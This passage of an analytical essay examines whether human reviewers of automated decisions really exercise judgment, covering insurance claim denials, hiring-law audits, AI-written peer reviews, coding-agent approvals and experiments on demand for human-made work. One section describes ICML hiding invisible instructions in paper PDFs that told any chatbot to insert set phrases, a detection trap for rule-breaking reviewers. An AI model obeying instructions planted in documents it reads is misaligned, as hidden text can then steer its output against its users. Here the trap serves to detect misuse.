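The judge made that ruling about the plan's meaning on the assumption that the patients' allegations were true, and nobody has yet proved them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

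According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and two named plaintiffs remained. The parties were still questioning witnesses, and they proposed to finish arguing over whether the case could cover other patients in March 2027. More than three years after the story appeared, no court has decided how long the doctors spent reviewing claims.

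### Employers who classify themselves

Cigna had to involve a doctor, but employers that use hiring software can often choose whether a person decides. The law treats these employers differently depending on what they say they chose.

Some British employers told the ICO that their software only supported human decisions, because managers had to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates by hand. But these employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates.

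The ICO concluded that most of the employers it dealt with were really automating decisions, but it does not say how many it examined, so "most" could be a small number. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely. The employers the ICO examined may well have believed their own account, since they had a rule that managers should review everyone, but they had no evidence that managers followed it.

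Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for race and sex bias every year and to tell applicants about the tool. But the city's rules cover a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. A tool meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. Only the employer knows how it uses the score, so employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and nobody checks those decisions.

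In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools because recruiters kept enough discretion. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law.

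New York's state comptroller audited how the city enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had surveyed 32 companies and found one violation, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, N'dure reports in an article for the website Employsome. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the responsible department. The city has promised to handle complaints better and to investigate without waiting for one.

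As with Article 22, an employer can benefit from having a human who decides in name only. If it admits that its software makes the decisions, it must pay for an audit and publish results that may embarrass it.

### Peer review

Scientific peer review is a purer test, because human judgment is all that reviewers provide. Researchers read one another's papers, usually unpaid and anonymously, and advise journals and conferences on which to accept. If a reviewer hands the paper to a chatbot, the editor gets a review she could have generated herself in a minute.

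In November 2025, Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined all of the roughly 75,800 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI conferences. It classified 15,899 of them (21%) as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The organisers responded that they would use automated tools to look for breaches of the rules.

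Pangram's detector is an AI model trained on human text and on machine text about the same subjects. To estimate its error rate, the company ran it on reviews from ICLR 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It labelled none as fully AI-generated and about one in a thousand as lightly AI-edited. Even if it wrongly labelled one human review in a thousand as fully AI-generated, those errors would account for only about 76 of the 15,899.

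The 21% figure is therefore unlikely to be mostly false alarms, though Pangram has a commercial interest in it. The test on old reviews could understate today's false alarms if people who read chatbot prose every day have begun to write like it. The detector can also miss AI text that a reviewer has reworked.

The figure's meaning is even more uncertain. A reviewer might read a paper for three hours, write rough notes in Portuguese and ask a chatbot to turn them into English. Her review could look fully AI-generated even though the judgment was hers. Another reviewer might read only the abstract and then write every word himself.

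An earlier study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford gives some reason to suspect that less thought went into the AI-written reviews. They compared how often certain words appeared in reviews before and after ChatGPT's release, which let them estimate the amount of AI text across thousands of reviews without singling out any reviewer. At several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, they estimated that chatbots had written or substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the text. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and among reviewers who were less likely to answer the authors' replies. Both patterns suggest haste, although a careful reviewer with poor English might also submit late.

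The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned some reviewers from using AI and let others use it to understand papers and polish their writing. To detect chatbot use, the organisers hid instructions that human readers could not see in the papers' PDFs. The instructions told any chatbot to include two specific phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, so a given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being chosen.

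In March 2026, ICML's organisers announced that they had caught 506 reviewers using AI after agreeing not to. These reviewers had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. The organisers had checked the flagged reviews by hand. Many of the reviewers had submitted papers, and ICML rejected 497 papers as a penalty.

The trap provides much firmer evidence about individual reviewers than a detector's score. But it caught only people who gave a chatbot the PDF and left the phrases in, so 795 is a minimum. The difference between ICML's 1% and ICLR's 21% doesn't show that the threat of punishment worked, because the two conferences had different rules and counted different things.

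ICML also punished reviewers for breaking a promise about AI, which is easier to prove than a failure to think. The trap would not catch a reviewer who skimmed the paper and wrote three vague paragraphs by hand. Still, the organisers had found a penalty that mattered to unpaid volunteers, which conferences have rarely done.

### Approving what an agent does

People who use AI agents to write software also act as reviewers. By default, many agents ask permission before they change a file or run a command. Users can switch these requests off and let the agent approve its own actions.

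Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published figures on its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2026. New users let the agent approve all its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Anthropic has also reported that users accept 93% of the approval requests they do see, which gives them good reason to question whether the requests are needed.

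This looks like the habit of not checking that leads to full deferral, but in the same data experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between messages from the user.) Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

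That is plausible, and for software it may be the better way to supervise. A programmer can test the finished code and undo most mistakes, so she learns more from checking the result than from approving each file the agent opens.

But interruptions could have risen partly because users who have switched off the requests can no longer reject a step when the agent asks, and must interrupt it instead. Users who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who distrusted the agent may have left earlier. The figures don't measure how many of the agent's mistakes either group caught, so experienced users might be focusing their attention where it helps most, or they might be watching less closely and interrupting only when the agent makes an obvious mistake.

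In March 2026, Anthropic offered another way to avoid constant approval requests, in which a second AI model decides which actions are safe enough to run without the user's approval. This spares users a tedious job, but it also means the model decides when their judgment is needed.

### Why the paperwork looks the same

Cigna's refusal letters carried a doctor's name, and GMAC's affidavits carried a signature. An outsider who saw only those documents could not have told whether the doctor or signer had read the file.

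Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" is part of the problem. It comes from engineering, where the loop carries information from a machine's sensors to an operator and the operator's commands back to the machine. A system that decides who gets a loan usually has no such return path, so the phrase implies control that nobody has demonstrated. They call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, and suspect it wherever a human has "no evident effect" on decisions.

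This is a good test of advertising claims because it puts the burden of proof on whoever promotes the human's role. It is a less reliable test of the reviewer, because even a careful check of a nearly perfect system changes almost nothing. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to ask reviewers how often they override the AI and to watch them at work, which would help to distinguish careful review from careless review.

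In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) worry about police forces that use chatbots to summarise evidence or assess risks. With older software, an officer received a score and added what she knew about the case. A chatbot instead writes the analysis she would have written. To find an error in it, she must already know the right answer or work it out, and then the chatbot has saved her no time. Relins and Birks conclude that a force can't have both the full time saving and meaningful oversight.

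They offer no measurements, and they overstate their argument. Checking is often quicker than writing. An officer can confirm in seconds that a witness said the car was blue, if the summary points to the right page. Their argument is much stronger for omissions. If the summary leaves out a witness who saw a second man, the officer will find the gap only by reading all the statements, even if every sentence in the summary is accurate.

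The log will record that an officer approved the summary at 14:32, whether she read every statement, checked three quotations or was on the phone at the time.

### Records that would tell them apart

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for reviewers who lack the practical capacity to judge independently. They propose that organisations measure the average time per case, how often reviewers override the AI or pass a case to someone senior, and how many planted errors they detect. These measures are not equally good, but each would improve on a signature.

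The time spent on a review is most useful as evidence when it is very short. Nobody can weigh a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so if that figure is right, the reviewers did not weigh the claims. A long review time is much weaker evidence, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, and some will once they know their employer counts minutes.

A reviewer's reversal rate doesn't show how many errors the reviewer corrects. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets ten wrong. The reviewer from the earlier insurance example, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 1% of correct decisions, would reverse about 16 cases, six of them rightly. A reviewer who reversed 16 cases at random would have the same rate but would most likely correct none of the errors. An employer would have to re-examine the reversed cases to tell the two reviewers apart, and a target for reversals would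 only encourage random ones.

Planted errors are the best of these measures because they test the reviewer's judgment directly, and a few are enough to expose someone who isn't looking. Given five planted errors, a reviewer who approves everything would miss them all, while one who catches 60% of errors would do so only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

Airports already use this method. Software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. In 2015, American news organisations reported that undercover investigators had still got banned items through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests covered searches of passengers as well as bags, but they suggest that people can do well on the errors an employer plants and miss others, so the planted cases have to keep changing.

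Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend that reviewers justify important decisions in their own words, but the ICLR reviews suggest that some would have AI write the justification.

### Signers with something to lose

To make foreclosure signatures meaningful again, New York's courts began in October 2010 to require the lender's lawyer to vouch personally for the papers. On the form, published by the Westchester County Clerk, the lawyer affirms under penalty of perjury that she spoke on a specific date to a specific representative of the lender, who told her that he had personally reviewed the records and confirmed that the court papers were accurate. The courts warned that lawyers could face disciplinary action over defective cases.

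Robo-signers had already faced the threat of perjury, because they too swore to their affidavits. The form now required the signature of a lawyer, who can lose her licence and her career, whereas Stephan kept his job at GMAC and moved to another unit. It also gave the representative's name and a date, so the judge could call him and ask what he had read.

Some judges required the new form at once. The judge in *OneWest Bank, F.S.B. v Drayton* demanded it a day after the announcement. He also asked why a bank employee who signed papers in that case had signed papers in another case as a vice-president of Deutsche Bank.

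Personal liability did not make every lawyer careful. Less than six weeks after the rule took effect, a Brooklyn lawyer affirmed that his client's papers were complete and accurate. The judge read them and found that they were incomplete and contained a defective verification, according to a ruling quoted in *Lenders & Their Attorneys Continue To Litter U.S. Courtrooms With False Affirmations* (2010).

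Many other lawyers stopped signing. New foreclosure cases in the state fell steeply in 2011, and in thousands of existing cases the lender's lawyer did not file the affirmation needed to proceed. Housing lawyers called these stalled cases the "shadow docket". Other things were also slowing foreclosures at the time, including servicers' decisions to halt them while they reviewed their paperwork. But lawyers would have had little reason to delay a case for months to avoid a formality, so their reluctance is good evidence that they no longer saw the signature as one.

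Homeowners waited while interest and fees built up, and they often could not get the settlement conference they were entitled to under state law until the lawyer filed the form. In 2013, the legislature responded by requiring lawyers to certify, when they first filed a case, that they had reviewed the facts.

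## Surveys and experiments on whether people want a human to decide

A homeowner facing foreclosure may want a person to read her file only because a careful reader might find a mistake, or she may feel that nobody should lose a home unless another person has considered the case. Surveys and experiments give some idea of how common each attitude is and how little human involvement can satisfy people.

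### What people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults about AI agents between April and July 2026 (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, money and mental health, and said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They answered "the entire amount" in 15% of cases and "none" in 16%, and most answers fell in between.

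People were most likely to reject AI for mental health tasks, such as support during emotional distress. They wanted no AI involvement in 32% of these tasks, compared with 10% of travel tasks. They would hand over a medical task completely only 10% of the time, but a communication task 25% of the time. Opinions on personal finance were divided, with the second-highest share of people who wanted no AI and the third-highest share who wanted it to do everything.

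Trust in the AI predicted these answers much better than worry that automation would make life less fulfilling. People who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted it to do more of the task, by about 0.47 points. People who were one point more worried wanted it to do less, but only by 0.08 points. These are correlations, but they suggest that much of the reluctance comes from distrust of the AI rather than from valuing human involvement for its own sake, and could fade as people come to trust the technology.

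Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that many people would let an AI do the work while keeping the final say. One respondent wanted it to find appointment times but to ask "for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, only 8.8% of the usable written answers included an explicit request for review, approval or the last word. Two-thirds included a much vaguer request for help or collaboration.

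The survey probably understates the general public's reluctance, because everyone in it had used AI and 62% felt positive about it. It also mostly covers tasks that people might otherwise do themselves. Someone who insists on planning her own holiday wants a human to decide, but she won't hire a travel agent to do it.

The payment questions don't measure demand for human work either, because they were about what people would pay for an AI to do each task. The median was $10 for a single use and $5 a month. People would pay nothing for a single use in 29% of cases overall and 44% of cases for mental health. A respondent who would pay nothing for an AI counsellor may want a human one or may expect chatbots to be free.

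National polls have found firmer resistance. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 American adults on AI in hiring and medicine. It found that 71% opposed letting employers use AI to make the final hiring decision, while only 7% supported it. Pew also found that 60% would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment, even though the question kept the doctor involved.

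Pew asked these questions within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so opinions may have changed since. In a 2025 Pew survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite, half of American adults were still more worried than excited about AI in daily life, and most wanted more say in how it is used. But people give up nothing when they tell a pollster that a human should decide, so polls are poor evidence of what they would give up to have a human decide.

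### Human and robot judges

For the courts, experiments are more informative than polls. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man who loses a legal decision. Depending on the version, he is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Some participants read that a human had decided and others that an algorithm had, both described as highly competent. Participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair on a seven-point scale when the algorithm decided. In a second experiment, which used only the bail case and had 5,086 participants, the gap was 0.58 points.

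The researchers also varied the procedure. In some versions John got a hearing, and if an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed what he said. In some, anyone could trace how much each factor had counted towards the decision. In the second experiment, the hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and the traceable reasoning by 0.30. An algorithm with both scored about the same as a human judge with neither.

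However, human judges gained at least as much from hearings and explanations as the algorithm did, so the gap between them hardly narrowed when both followed the same procedure. The comparison matters mainly where human courts are too busy to hold hearings or explain their decisions, and an AI could do both.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also estimated why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. The sense that the judge understood John's point of view accounted for 12%, and the sense that John had been able to put his case for only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers could not test. If the estimates are roughly right, most people who want a human judge want one because they expect a better decision. The gap was also no larger for a prison sentence than for a camera, which fits this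 explanation.

This kind of demand should shrink as people see evidence that the algorithm is accurate, and it may already be weak in some settings. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) ran two experiments for *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* and concluded that jurors do not inherently avoid an algorithm's judgment.

### The same words under two labels

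People may prefer a human judge because they expect better work from one. To find out whether they value human judgment for its own sake, researchers have to keep the work the same and change only who people think did it.

In nine studies with 6,282 people, Rubin and colleagues (2025, *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*) asked participants to describe an emotional experience and then gave them a sympathetic reply. An AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did, and felt better after reading them.

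According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that mainly showed understanding got almost the same ratings whether people thought a human or an AI had written them. When replies expressed shared feeling or concern, people preferred those labeled as human. That preference is reasonable, because software can work out that a widower is lonely, but telling him "I feel for you" means little if the writer feels nothing.

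Because the replies did not differ, only the participants' beliefs about the writer can explain the difference in ratings. This is good evidence of intrinsic demand, since people valued being cared about by a person separately from anything in the reply. But that demand is also easy to exploit. Participants felt better when they thought they had a human's attention, although no human had written to them, so a company that told the same lie could charge the price of a human counsellor for a chatbot.

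Some participants suspected that an AI had helped write their supposedly human reply, and they rated it lower. The researchers did not assign these suspicions at random, so a disappointing reply may have caused the suspicion. But if suspicion does lower the value of a reply, counselling services that pass off AI replies as human would also hurt honest services, as sellers of bad used cars hurt sellers of good ones in Akerlof's model.

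Rubin and colleagues also offered people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, they reported that some were willing to wait up to two years for the human. Nautilus put the share at 40%. It is hard to believe that two people in five would really wait two years for a note from a stranger. More tellingly, people were willing to wait just as long for a human who would only read what they had written and never reply. Such a reader produces nothing to compare with a machine's work, so a better machine is no substitute. The writer would also have no way of knowing whether the person had read it.

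The preference for humans looks weaker when people can choose freely and the labels are true. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which people chose between a human reply and an AI reply and got the kind they chose. On average they chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said those replies made them feel more heard. This held even in the last study, where people wrote about their own lives and the human replies came from strangers recruited online.

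Participants chose people even though the AI's replies seemed better, as intrinsic demand would predict. But 57% is not far from the 50% expected by chance, and participants in the first three studies made 16 or 20 choices each, so some may have alternated out of curiosity. In two of the studies, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. People would presumably choose a friend more often than a stranger, but friends aren't usually paid for their sympathy.

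Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, describe an earlier experiment that fits this pattern. People felt equally heard by humans and AI when replies were labeled accurately, apparently because the AI's better replies offset the penalty for being labeled as AI.

### Job applicants who chose the machine

People looking for work have more at stake than people rating messages in a study. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company to randomly assign 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

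eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who had the choice took the AI interviewer. The most likely reason is that it let them book an interview sooner. They chose it even though applicants found it significantly less natural than a human interviewer and technical faults disrupted about 7% of its interviews.

Applicants interviewed by AI don't seem to have been worse off. A summary in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reports that AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly and were about as likely to accept an offer after either. Professional recruiters had not expected the AI to do so well.

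This is consistent with Pew's finding that 71% opposed AI making final hiring decisions, because human recruiters made every hiring decision in the experiment, whether a person or an AI conducted the interview. Applicants gave up a human interviewer, but they were never offered the option of having AI make the decision too. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews as notes from human ones, so applicants interviewed by AI may have received more human attention at the decision stage.

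The experiment still seriously weakens the case that demand for human attention will protect jobs. Most of these applicants gave up a conversation with a person for a more convenient appointment. They might not do the same with a therapist, because few people go to a call-centre interview hoping that the interviewer will care about them.

### A brief review is enough

In courts and hospitals, a person often reviews the AI's recommendations. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested whether people consider this arrangement fair. In two experiments, 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions, and again considered an algorithm on its own less fair than a human. The gap disappeared when a human with final authority reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally.

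White and conservative participants were fully reassured, but Black liberals were only partly reassured. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found the same general pattern among 264 people, who saw decisions made by a human and an AI together much as they saw human decisions.

In-Mind reviews similar findings from other fields and gives several reasons for them. People expect a human overseer to catch errors and to notice what is unusual about their case. They assume she could explain the decision, they might change her mind, and someone will be held responsible if the decision is wrong. Even a human whose role is purely symbolic can make the process feel more familiar, as the picture of a bank card does when someone pays by phone.

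Most of these expectations are about what the overseer can do, and they may be false. Patients trust a software diagnosis more when a doctor oversees it, even though the doctor may be no better able than they are to explain it, or may have no power to change it.

A token human does not satisfy everyone, however. In the empathy studies, any AI involvement lowered people's ratings, even when a person had supposedly edited the AI's reply. Moritz Reis and colleagues found a similar effect for medical advice in a 2024 study. People rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed a doctor and an AI had produced it together than when they believed a doctor had worked alone. Adding a human to an AI may therefore reassure people who want a fair ruling more than people who want someone's care, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

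Where a brief review satisfies people, suppliers have a reason to provide nothing more. If the parties to an arbitration trust a ruling as much after a six-minute check as after an hour-long one, a company that pays for the longer check only raises its costs. The parties may sincerely want someone to catch the software's mistakes, but they reward the company just for announcing that someone is checking.

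The same problem could affect the hearings and explanations that made robot judges seem fairer. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia warn that a court could hold long hearings that never change the outcome, or give soothing but untrue explanations.

### Whether people would object if they knew

One could reply that people accept a brief review only because they imagine a conscientious reviewer, and would object if they knew what she actually did. Some evidence supports this. Patients sued Cigna after reporters published the figure of 1.2 seconds per claim, and the participants who suspected that a machine was behind their "human" reply were less pleased with it. On this view, people want genuine judgment, and suppliers who provide less are cheating them.

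The later court experiments make the reply harder to accept, because participants read that the review was brief and it made no difference to them. They may have pictured an experienced judge who needs only a few minutes, which is still far longer than 1.2 seconds. Each participant also assessed only one kind of court, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice for a seminar on the research, and people often ignore a quantity when they have nothing to compare it with. Someone who saw a brief and a thorough review side by side might well prefer the thorough one, and even pay for it.

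People can object only if they find out, and courts and hospitals have little reason to tell them how long reviewers take. Regulators could require these institutions to publish the share of planted errors that their reviewers catch, which would give the public a specific figure to complain about. But this might not help human reviewers, because patients who learned that the doctor checking the software caught only a fifth of its mistakes might decide they didn't need a doctor to check it, rather than demand a more careful one.

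## Payment experiments on human-made products

People can say they prefer human-made products without having to act on it, so several teams have measured how much money or effort people will give up for human-made stories, songs, pictures and computer games. Some found a premium for human work and others found none.

### What a label does to opinions

Most earlier experiments asked only for ratings, usually of the same work under a human or an AI label. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), which reviews this research, people who saw an AI label liked paintings less and thought them less beautiful, less profound and worth less. They did so even when they said they couldn't tell human and AI works apart. Ratings also fell when people judged a picture first and then learned that AI had made it.

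For their 2023 study, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, C. Blaine Horton Jr. and colleagues ran six experiments with nearly 3,000 people, using 28 images randomly labelled as human-made or AI-made, according to Nautilus' *We're Biased Against AI-Made Art* (2023). People valued art labelled as AI-made 62% less than art labelled as human-made, Columbia Business School reports. The gap was smaller when they couldn't compare the two directly, and a human label helped a picture only if it appeared beside pictures labelled as AI-made.

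Yunhao Zhang and a co-author at MIT Sloan found a different pattern. Their participants rated work more highly when they knew a person had made it, but knowing that AI had made it didn't lower their ratings. Without labels, they preferred the AI's work. The practical meaning for a human artist is much the same, since an honest label puts her ahead in both studies. But people can say a picture is worth $100 without having to buy it.

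### Getting people to name their real price

Even when real money is involved, buyers may not answer honestly. A buyer who has to pay whatever price she names will name less than the picture is worth to her, hoping for a bargain.

A second-price auction removes that temptation. Everyone submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a print is worth £5 to a bidder. If she bids £4 and her strongest rival bids £4.50, she misses the chance to buy it for £4.50. If she bids £7 and the rival bids £6, she wins but pays £6 for something worth £5 to her. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does, so she does best by bidding exactly £5.

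Lane, Pickard and colleagues studied preferences between human-made and AI-generated products in *A Silver Lining?* (2026). Under their plan for an auction experiment, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), each person gets £12 and bids against three others in ten auctions, either for art prints or for mugs with a haiku on them. Only one auction, picked at random, counts, so nobody has to save money for a later lot. Each bidder sees only human-made or only AI-generated items and knows which. Beforehand, the researchers discard any picture or poem whose origin other participants can guess, so that bidders have to rely on what they are told.

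A random price can replace the rival bidders. The buyer names the most she would pay, a spinner picks a price, and she buys at that price if it is below her maximum. As in the auction, she does best to answer truthfully because her answer can't change the price. With both methods, people often bid with money the researchers have just given them, which they may spend more freely than their wages.

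### A lower opinion at the same price

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) collected ratings and payments from the same readers. The 654 Americans read about the acclaimed author Jason Brown, then read the first half of a short story that GPT-4 had written in his style. The researchers told half of them that ChatGPT had written the story and let the other half assume that Brown had.

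In the story, a professor struggling with his novel gets an email from a student who has used AI for an assignment. The story breaks off as he starts to reply. The researchers asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of dull typing they would do for it. A random price determined who got to read on.

Readers who thought ChatGPT had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower and found it more predictable and less authentic, although the text was identical. Yet the two groups' average offers for the ending differed by only 0.2 cents, about 1%, and the typing time they offered differed by about two seconds. Over a third of all participants said they would pay more for a human's writing. Those people rated the story half a standard deviation lower when it had the AI label, but they didn't offer noticeably less for the ending.

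Ratings and payments can differ partly because they measure different things. The readers judged whether the story deserved a place in a top literary journal and whether its narrator sounded authentic. A reader can answer no to both and still want to know what the professor tells his student.

Participants can also use a low rating to object to AI without spending any money. Of those who said they would pay more for human writing, 64% gave writers' livelihoods as a reason and about a third gave ethical or environmental concerns. These may be good reasons to give an AI-written story a low rating, but they have no bearing on how interesting its ending is.

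The gap between ratings and payments may also be smaller than it looks. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. At that rate, the label's effect on ratings, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations, would have lowered offers by only 1.3 cents, from an average of about 18. Abel and Johnson's statistics imply a margin of error of roughly two cents, so their experiment could easily have missed that. The experiment is good evidence that these readers would not pay a large premium, but it does not rule out a small one.

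The set-up may also have hidden some demand. The readers decided what to pay halfway through the story, whereas bookshop customers decide before they start reading. They also decided in private, while some people buy a novel partly to be seen reading it. Because everyone had read about Brown first, even the story with the AI label carried some of his prestige.

### When the machine's version is better

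Keeping the story the same isolates the effect of the label, but shoppers usually choose between different products, and the AI's may be better.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market to find out what happens then. Their three studies involved 1,025 people and more than 1,600 computer games. In Study 1, each of 296 participants designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as a copy of Tetris, and sent three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, testing the result after each round.

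The human designers competed against a language model working alone. It received one standard request to make the same plain game more creative, engaging and fun, and wrote a single message to the same coding agent. Unlike the designers, it could not try out the game and improve it.

Participants then tried one another's games and the AI's. For each game, they named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain original, and a spinner set the price. On average, they offered $0.47 for a game the AI had designed and $0.37 for one a person had designed.

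Study 2 recruited 180 professionals (game developers, graphic designers and content creators), since amateurs might be expected to lose to the AI. In Study 3, 549 new buyers priced the games, and the professionals' games also earned less than the AI's. Buyers found the AI's games more fun, more polished and more creative. This may be partly because the AI included more ideas. Its message averaged 235 words, compared with 89 words of instructions per game from professionals and 60 from amateurs.

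The designers had not expected this result. Amateurs thought they would beat the AI by 9 cents a game, and professionals thought they would beat it by 17 cents. They changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

To test whether buyers valued a human designer for her own sake, the researchers told some of them who had designed each game. Across Studies 1 and 3, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human-designed games without labels and 6.0 cents more with them. Buyers remembered the labels correctly for 93% of the games, so they had noticed them. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

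Conlon and Schwardmann correctly report no evidence of a preference for human-made products, but their data don't rule out a modest one. The labels narrowed the AI's lead by 0.8 cents, and the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about six cents either way. A human label could therefore have been worth nearly seven cents, almost a fifth of the average price of a human-designed game, without the experiment detecting it. In Study 1 alone, the lead fell from 11.8 to 7.5 cents, which could reflect a real preference or chance. The data show much more clearly that the labels did not put the human designers ahead.

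This experiment is unusually relevant to the demand for human judgment because judgment was nearly all the designers contributed, and buyers would not pay noticeably more for it. The designers decided what the game should be like and whether each change had improved it, while the AI wrote the code. Their judgment passes the counterfactual test, since somebody with other ideas would have ended up with a different game.

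AI versions of watercolour landscapes also drew higher bids than the originals in auctions for *The Creativity of AI* (Prisse, 2026). Prisse commissioned the originals, along with commercial logos and charcoal drawings of animals, and had an image generator make new versions of them all. But the AI based its landscapes on a painter's work, so the higher bids were not for the work of AI alone.

In music, a label seems to matter more. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement compared human-made and AI-generated songs in 2024 and told only some listeners which were which. Listeners liked the AI songs better, but those who knew AI had made a song were less keen to hear it again and would pay less for it. Most of this effect came from pop listeners. In a separate experiment with only electronic dance music, disclosure did not lower ratings.

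This difference makes sense because pop fans often follow a singer's life as well as her songs, while many dance tracks come from producers few listeners could name. The article doesn't say whether listeners had to pay what they offered. It also doesn't say how far the offers fell, so the fall might have put human musicians ahead or only reduced the AI's lead.

That comparison matters more to a musician than whether a premium exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that listeners would pay 20 cents extra for a song because a person made it, but 30 cents extra for the AI's song because it sounds better. They would buy the AI's song even though they prefer human work. An experiment that changed only the label would measure the 20-cent premium for human work but not the 30-cent premium for better sound.

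### Owning the only copy

The strongest evidence of a premium comes from an art experiment by Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas that McGurk and Khachaturov cite. In the experiment, which Imas describes in *What will be scarce?*, people bid for physical prints. The researchers varied how much AI had supposedly contributed and whether a print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made art by 44%, compared with 21% for AI-generated art.

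Each percentage compares the price of a unique print with the price of one of many copies, so the 44% doesn't mean that people paid 44% more for human art than for AI art. Suppose people would pay $10 for either kind of print if there were many copies. A unique human-made print would then sell for $14.40 and a unique AI-generated one for $12.10. The human artist would earn about 19% more, but only on the unique print.

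Mandel and Imas think buyers see AI art as easy to reproduce, no matter how many copies the seller says exist. Buyers have some reason to see it this way, because the seller can use the same model to generate another picture in the same style in a minute, while a painter would have to paint the picture again.

In an earlier experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarász, which didn't involve AI, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a randomly chosen group would not be allowed to buy it. The bidders were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. The effect disappeared when they knew that the excluded people wanted the product less. They apparently enjoyed having something that others wanted and couldn't get.

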